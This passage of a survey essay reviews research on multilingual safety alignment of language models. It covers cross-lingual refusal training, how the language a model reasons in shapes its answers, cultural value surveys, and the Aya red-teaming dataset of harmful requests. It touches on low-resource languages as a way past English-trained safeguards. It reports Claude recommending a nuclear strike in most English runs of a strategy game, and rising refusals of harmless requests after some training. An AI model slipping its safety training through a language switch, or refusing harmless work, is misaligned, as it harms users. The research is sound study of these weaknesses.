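With this goal added, the average share of safe answers in Qwen2.5-7B rose to 95.9%, and the Swahili share rose to 92.8%. The training needed translated requests but no answers in other languages. On a separate test in five languages not used in the training, harmful responses fell from 8.1% to 0.5%, compared with 3.6% for English DPO alone.

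The large gain in Swahili calls for some caution. Only 6% of the original model's Swahili answers were safe on the first test, yet only 31% were harmful on the second. The tests use different requests, which may explain some of this mismatch, but the first test may also count many garbled answers as unsafe. If so, part of the gain came from the model refusing requests it had previously answered with nonsense.

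Other researchers try to transfer the English behaviour itself. *MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers a safe answer to an unsafe one in English, then trains the model to show the same preference in other languages. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) calculates a small change to the weights that makes harmful requests in low-resource languages produce hidden states like those from English requests the model refuses. The calculation needs only a few example requests and no further training.

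### Letting a model teach itself

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, use one model as both teacher and student. The student sees a harmful request in, say, Bengali. The teacher sees the same request together with its English version and an instruction to reason in English before answering in Bengali. Training brings the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's. It gives most weight to tokens where the teacher is confident and the student disagrees:

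weight = (teacher's certainty) × (1 − student's probability for the teacher's preferred token)

The researchers trained on requests in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali and tested in ten languages. The best version, which used both the English request and an instruction to reason in English, reduced the average harmful response rate of Llama 3 8B from 21.2% to 2.0%. In Swahili, which they did not train on, the rate fell from 69.5% to 4.1%. The average was 7.0% without the instruction and 8.0% without the English request. The model therefore already had much of the ability it needed to refuse in other languages, but a Swahili request alone often failed to activate it.

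The method works only if the model is already safe in English and can write the other language. With one version of the method, Qwen3-8B still had a 63.8% failure rate in Swahili after training, but 57.1% of its answers were invalid and only 6.7% were unsafe.

### Building data in many languages

*How I Aligned Your Model* describes a way to produce the missing training data. An AI model turns a harmful English request into a template by replacing the phrases that make it harmful with labelled blanks, such as one for an illegal substance. It then translates the template and fills the blanks with harmful, harmless or local terms. Well-trained models often refuse to translate harmful requests, and translating a template avoids this. The method produced more than a million training requests in 44 languages and a separate test set in 60 languages. Because the harmless requests are worded almost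 the same as the harmful ones, the data can be used both to train models to tell them apart and to test whether they can.

The researchers fine-tuned several models on this data and then used DPO. In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful responses on the 60-language test fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, and safety improved almost as much in languages missing from the training data as in the others.

The three approaches differ in what they require and what they cost.

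| Approach | Data needed in other languages | Harmful responses | General exam score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between languages (Qwen2.5-7B) | Translated requests | 17.3 → 0.7 | 55.2 → 52.7 |
| Self-teaching (Llama 3 8B) | Translated requests | 21.2 → 2.0 | 48.2 → 48.2 |
| Templates (Llama 3.1 8B) | Requests and answers | 15.9 → 2.0 | 72.0 → 63.6 |

All figures are percentages. The models, languages and tests differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the approaches. The first two exams cover many languages, while the third is in English.

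The template method had the clearest side effects. Llama's score on school math problems fell from 84.0% to 68.5%, perhaps partly because of the quality of the general training data the researchers mixed in. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8% in the Olmo model and from 4.5% to 5.3% in Llama, but fell from 10.3% to 6.3% in the Apertus model. These refusal rates may be too high, because human reviewers accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked.

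Self-teaching preserved general ability much better than ordinary fine-tuning on safe answers, which cut Llama 3's exam score from 48.2% to 17.7% in the same study. The effect of agreement training depended on the model. Gemma-2-9B's score, for example, rose from 49.3% to 54.6%. Bu and colleagues found that applying the agreement goal to the middle layers instead of the last layer damaged Qwen's multilingual ability less but produced smaller safety gains.

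Most of these methods assume that the English response is the right one to copy. *MPO* makes this assumption explicit by calling safety guidelines universal principles, which amounts to accepting premise 4.

### The language of reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, often in English even when the user writes in another language. Reasoning in English might make their English safety training apply in these conversations too.

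Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ACTR*, tested this on Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. For each harmful request in one of six other languages, they replaced the model's reasoning with the reasoning it had produced for the English version. The average harmful response rate hardly changed, from 16.1% to 16.0% for Qwen and from 8.4% to 8.0% for Gemma, so the reasoning was not the main problem. On one test, Qwen reasoned safely but answered unsafely for 14.0% of the Nepali requests and none of the English ones. The researchers propose training that rewards the model when its reasoning and answer agree.

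This doesn't contradict the success of self-teaching, because self-teaching trained the model to act on its English reasoning, while *ACTR*'s replacement experiment didn't change the model's weights.

The language of the reasoning used in safety training seems to matter less than the language of the requests. Al Sahili (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"*, trained a small reasoning model and tested it in five languages. The average share of safe answers was 37% before training and 66% after training on English examples. It was 81% after training on translated requests with English reasoning, and 83% when the reasoning was translated too. Most of the gain over English-only training therefore came from translating the requests, although Al Sahili emphasises the benefit of translating the reasoning. The two-point gain from translating the reasoning could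 easily be chance, as it was measured in one small model.

Making a finished model reason in the user's language has mixed effects on safety and can make answers less accurate. *Language Matters* (2025) found that it made the model QwQ-32B safer in Japanese, Korean, Chinese and Spanish, but less safe in Russian. In *When Models Reason in Your Language* (2025), models prompted to reason in the user's language did so more than 90% of the time, up from about half, but got fewer hard problems right.

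The language a model reasons in can also change its judgement when the request stays the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked models to advise a fictional country in a strategy game. The country was the only one with nuclear weapons and was already winning, so a strike was unnecessary, though it would guarantee victory. Touchent ran each combination of prompt and reasoning language 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

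| Share of runs in which Claude chose to strike | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in English | 93% | 37% |
| Prompt in Japanese | 80% | 7% |

Telling Claude which language to reason in had a large effect by itself. When the English prompt included no such instruction, Claude chose to strike in only 40% of runs. The choice of language had no such effect on five of the nine models tested, which recommended a strike in most runs regardless. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons focuses more on their victims, and that a model reasoning in Japanese is more likely to draw on those associations.

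## Where cultures disagree about harm and values

In Touchent's strategy game, Claude chose a nuclear strike much less often when it reasoned in Japanese, although the facts of the game were the same. Calling either answer a mistake requires a standard for what is right, and Premise 4 assumes that all cultures share one.

### Understanding, recognising and judging

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether it would be wrong to have an abortion, and mentions that a neighbour has offered her some unlabelled pills. She could write in Dutch or Arabic, with exactly the same meaning in either language. The model needs a concept of abortion, and it needs to identify the danger, since unlabelled pills could injure her whatever language she speaks. It also has to take a position on whether an abortion would be wrong, or leave that judgement to her. Concepts shared across languages can help it interpret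 the question and identify the danger, but they don't settle whether an abortion would be wrong. Even the legal risk depends on where she lives, because abortion laws differ among Arabic-speaking countries.

The World Values Survey asks people around the world whether abortion is justifiable. In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) measured how much the average answers differed between 11 countries, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. The result was 0.45 for abortion and 0.07 for the importance of family, though the comparison is rough because the two questions use different answer scales. They then asked ten language models the same questions in each country's main language. The models' figure for abortion was only 0.07, so their answers hardly varied with the language.

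Abortion is an extreme case. It was one of ten ethical questions that the researchers chose because countries disagreed about them so strongly.

### Does the prompt language change the answers?

*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023) tested five models with English prompts and found that their answers favoured the values of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Prompts in other languages might have produced different answers.

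Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested this with models from 2024 and earlier, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a Chinese model from DeepSeek. They used 63 questions from two surveys and collected 332,640 answers. Some prompts changed only the language and asked the model to answer as a human. Others, written in either the local language or English, also named a culture, for example by asking for the perspective of a Turkish person.

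*LLMs and Cultural Values* reports how closely models' answers to 23 World Values Survey questions correlated with people's answers across countries. The average correlation was 0.23 when only the prompt's language changed, 0.38 when the prompt also named the culture, and 0.44 when the prompt named the culture but was in English. Naming the culture in an English prompt therefore worked better than prompting in the local language.

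The researchers also correlated the models' whole pattern of answers with that of people in each country. The table shows the results for six languages.

| Prompt language and matching country | Only the language changed: match with that country | Only the language changed: match with Americans | English prompt naming the culture: match with that country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic (Egypt) | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.48 |
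| Hindi (India) | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Persian (Iran) | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Turkish (Turkey) | 0.28 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| Chinese (China) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| Portuguese (Brazil) | 0.36 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

The answers resembled those of Americans far more than those of people in the matching country, whichever of these languages the prompt was in. Prompting in a country's own language did bring the answers closer to those of its people. Using Arabic rather than another language improved the match with Egyptians by 0.13, but using Portuguese improved the match with Brazilians by only 0.01.

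Naming a culture in a prompt can produce a caricature. When asked to answer as a Russian, Llama several times began with "Comrade". When English prompts asked for the perspective matched with Egypt, the answers were closer to those of Iranians (0.67) than of Egyptians (0.48), though the Egyptian survey left out four questions about sex. The official translations of the survey also differ, which makes the human answers harder to compare. For example, the German version of a question about casual sex specifies frequently changing partners, while the English version does not.

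Newer studies also find that the effect of language depends on the model. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compared prompts in English and the local language, with the user's country stated. In the local language, Claude's answers gave more weight to the group, while Gemini's gave more weight to personal autonomy. In *Calibrated to Whom?*, Asseri and Asseri (2026) had a model called JEV answer as various Saudi and American characters. The two groups' answers differed in the direction that human surveys suggest, but by less in Arabic than in English.

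The wording of the task also matters. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 survey questions, using 13 combinations of language and country. Naming a country often changed the models' answers substantially, but not always towards the answers its people give. Three of the four models did best when asked to predict how people there would answer.

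### What models know about local norms

A model could correctly predict that most people in a country disapprove of something without expressing disapproval in its own answers. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested how well models predict such views, using a survey of more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The participants, mostly students, rated 150 scenarios that each placed a behaviour, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, in a particular situation. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro estimated the average rating in each society.

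The models' estimates varied less than half as much between societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at identifying which societies were stricter, with average correlations between 0.23 and 0.33. They did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary behaviours such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more explicitly about cultural differences that involve vulgarity.

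In a smaller test with 16 societies, prompts in the local language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. But societies that share a language can still disagree. Among the 16, Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire and given different ratings. None of the four models reproduced that difference, in English or in Arabic.

When the prompt named no society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings second closest to its estimates for the United States. Real American ratings were not as close, ranking between 4th and 24th out of 90. By default, then, these models apply something like their own idea of American norms, and that idea is partly wrong.

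### Does better language skill bring better cultural fit?

Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked whether models that handle a language better also represent its speakers' views better. They tested three of Google's Gemma models and three of OpenAI's in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese. They prompted each model to imagine surveying random people on a topic, used another model to label the imagined answers as for or against, and compared the share in favour with real survey results.

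Language skill and cultural fit rose together in all four languages among the Gemma models, but only in English among the OpenAI models. In Dutch, the more skilled OpenAI models fitted worse, and in Danish and Portuguese there was no clear relationship. With three models per family, a single unusual model could change any of these trends. Still, the OpenAI results show that better language skill doesn't guarantee better cultural fit. Even the best fit was a correlation of only about 0.4.

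The bias towards American values also varied by language. In Dutch, five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones. Three models showed this bias in Danish, and none did in Portuguese. A model's consistency predicted its cultural fit better than its language skill did. Many models gave different answers when a question on the same topic was worded slightly differently, so part of what looks like cultural bias may be noise.

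### Moral dilemmas in 107 languages

*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models on moral dilemmas, which require a choice, whereas surveys mostly ask for opinions. It used data from the Moral Machine, an experiment that collected about 40 million judgements from people around the world. In each scenario, a self-driving car's brakes fail and it must hit one of two groups. The researchers wrote 460 scenarios and translated them into 107 languages with Google Translate.

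The scenarios test six preferences: for humans over pets, more lives over fewer, women over men, the young over the old, the fit over the less fit, and people of high status over people of low status. For each preference, let p be the share of cases in which people save the first group and q the share in which the model does. The misalignment score is

√( (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … + (p₆ − q₆)² )

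which runs from 0 to √6, or about 2.45. Only three models, all versions of Llama, scored below 0.6. A score of 0.6 means a difference of about 0.245 on each preference if all six differ equally.

The score compares how often people and a model make each choice, so a model that always sides with the majority scores worse than one that does so only as often as people do. If 80% of people would save humans over pets and a model always does, they differ by 0.2. GPT-4o mini, the worst-scoring model, always saved humans over pets, so part of its poor score reflects a lack of variety in its answers rather than a different moral view.

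The prompt language changed the choices. Llama 3.1 70B, the best-scoring model, gave more weight to animals in a group of languages that included Georgian and Filipino, and always saved the humans in all the others. Some of this difference could come from the translations, and it doesn't show that Georgian speakers care more about animals.

For most models, misalignment had no significant relationship with the number of people who speak a language. Llama 3.1 70B had a misalignment score of 0.58 in English, 0.38 in Chinese and 0.37 in Luxembourgish. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models match people's preferences about as well in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. But the number of speakers is a poor measure of a language's resources, as Quechua shows.

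Jin and colleagues also stress that the human judgements describe people's preferences and are not rules for how a car should behave. Even if many people preferred saving executives over homeless people, that preference could be wrong.

### Global and local harms

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful requests for testing models, a practice called *red-teaming*. The writers labelled each of the 7,419 requests in the resulting Aya red-teaming dataset as global or local. People across the world recognise a *global* harm, such as a request for help with suicide. Fully recognising a *local* harm takes knowledge of a culture or its history. In one Filipino request, the writer asks why the Badjao should not be educated. To see the harm, a reader has to know that the Badjao are an indigenous group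 whom the education system in the Philippines has left out.

About a third of the requests were labelled local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The share in English was 42%, so local harms are not limited to other languages. But the labels are based on what the writers believed people elsewhere would recognise, so they don't measure agreement between cultures.

A local harm also doesn't necessarily involve a disagreement about values. A Norwegian who learned who the Badjao are might well object to the question too. Similarly, Yong and colleagues mention a vulgar Chinese word for the penis that can be an insult or praise for someone with a remarkable talent. A model that knows both uses can tell them apart without taking a moral position. Such harms test whether a model recognises a harm, which is only part of what premise 4 requires.

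Aakanksha and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion weights on different kinds of harmful request, mixed with ordinary examples. The figures below show the percentage of responses that were harmful after fine-tuning followed by DPO.

| Safety examples used in training | Local requests | Global requests |
|---|---|---|
| Global only | 10.7 | 12.2 |
| Local only | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| Both | 10.6 | 12.9 |

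Before this training, the rates were about 26% for local requests and 36% for global ones. Training on either kind helped with the other, which suggests the model learned something general about harm. Local examples alone worked best for both, which is harder to explain.

GPT-4 judged these responses and appears to have missed many harmful ones. In a sample from the model trained on both kinds of request, people judged 30.5% of responses harmful, but GPT-4 judged only 14.4% harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement between GPT-4 and people as high, though they acknowledge that GPT-4 may be worse at judging local harms. A gap this large could easily distort differences of a few points between training mixtures.

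Newer datasets adapt requests to local circumstances on a larger scale. *How I Aligned Your Model* compares translated requests with versions that refer to local groups, institutions or events. The local versions led to fewer harmful responses from five of seven models on one test and six of seven on the other. On the first test, the rate of harmful responses fell from 5.3% to 2.6% for Llama 3.3 70B but rose from 10.1% to 12.2% for Apertus-8B.

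But the two versions exposed different weaknesses. When the researchers changed only the local details, fewer than half of the harmful behaviours they found appeared with both versions. Local requests are therefore worth adding to a test even when they are no harder for a model to refuse.

These requests still can't test premise 4, because each one's "harmful" label comes from an English original. The adapted African questions that Oppong and colleagues used also began as harmful English ones. Researchers would have to start from a culture's own judgements to find an act that it condemns but English-speaking raters accept.

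### Whose standard should a model follow?

Surveys can measure what people believe, but developers still have to decide which beliefs a model should follow. They could apply one standard everywhere, adapt the standard to each place, or keep a common core and vary the rest locally.

The case for a single safety standard is that people's protection shouldn't depend on the language they write in. A child with malaria needs the same treatment in Tanzania as in London. A single standard is also easier to test, and attackers can't get around it by switching to a language with looser rules.

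Critics can object that a supposedly universal rule may simply be the view of a few rich countries. The default answers of the models that Rigouts Terryn and Bulté tested were closest to those of people in the United States, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Defenders can reply that a rule's origin doesn't determine whether it is right, and that people anywhere can examine the reasons for it. This reply is convincing for a rule against helping someone commit murder, but less so for advice on whether adults should obey their parents, because people may weigh family duty and independence differently without anyone being mistaken.

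One advantage of local adaptation is that it accounts for the consequences users face. An answer that ignores the law where the pregnant woman lives could get her into serious trouble, and one that ignores her family could lead her to lose their support.

Deciding what counts as local is much harder. Portuguese is an official language in both Portugal and Brazil, which have distinct patterns of values, according to Rystrøm and colleagues. National averages also hide disagreement. If 70% of people in a country think abortion is wrong, a model that follows the average would tell every woman there that it is wrong, including those who disagree. The majority's view can also cause harm. If most people in a region thought that Badjao children should stay out of school, a model that adapted to local opinion would agree.

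Supporters of adaptation can reply that a model should respond to what users say about their own situation, rather than guess their values from their language or nationality. The model could also describe the range of local opinion instead of the average. This would help the woman who disagrees with her neighbours, but it would not help the Badjao children, because the person asking about them is not the one who would suffer.

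A common core with local variation is meant to avoid both problems. The model would refuse in every language to help with serious harm to others, but would adapt its advice on matters such as manners and family duties. The survey evidence fits this position fairly well. Values correlated positively between every pair of countries that Rystrøm and colleagues studied, mostly at 0.7 to 0.95, though answers to particular questions can differ widely.

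It is hard to decide what belongs in the core. Some people regard abortion as killing and others regard access to it as a basic right, so both groups would put it in the core, with opposite rules. Treating it as a matter of local custom would satisfy neither group. Defenders can reply that the dispute about abortion doesn't cast doubt on clear cases, such as warning the woman about the unlabelled pills. On the disputed question, the model could explain the law where she lives and the main arguments on each side, and leave the decision to her. Some people would still object that this information could help her do something gravely wrong, and others would object to any answer that treats her right as open to debate. Aligning the concept spaces more closely would not resolve the disagreement, because both groups already mean the same thing by "abortion".
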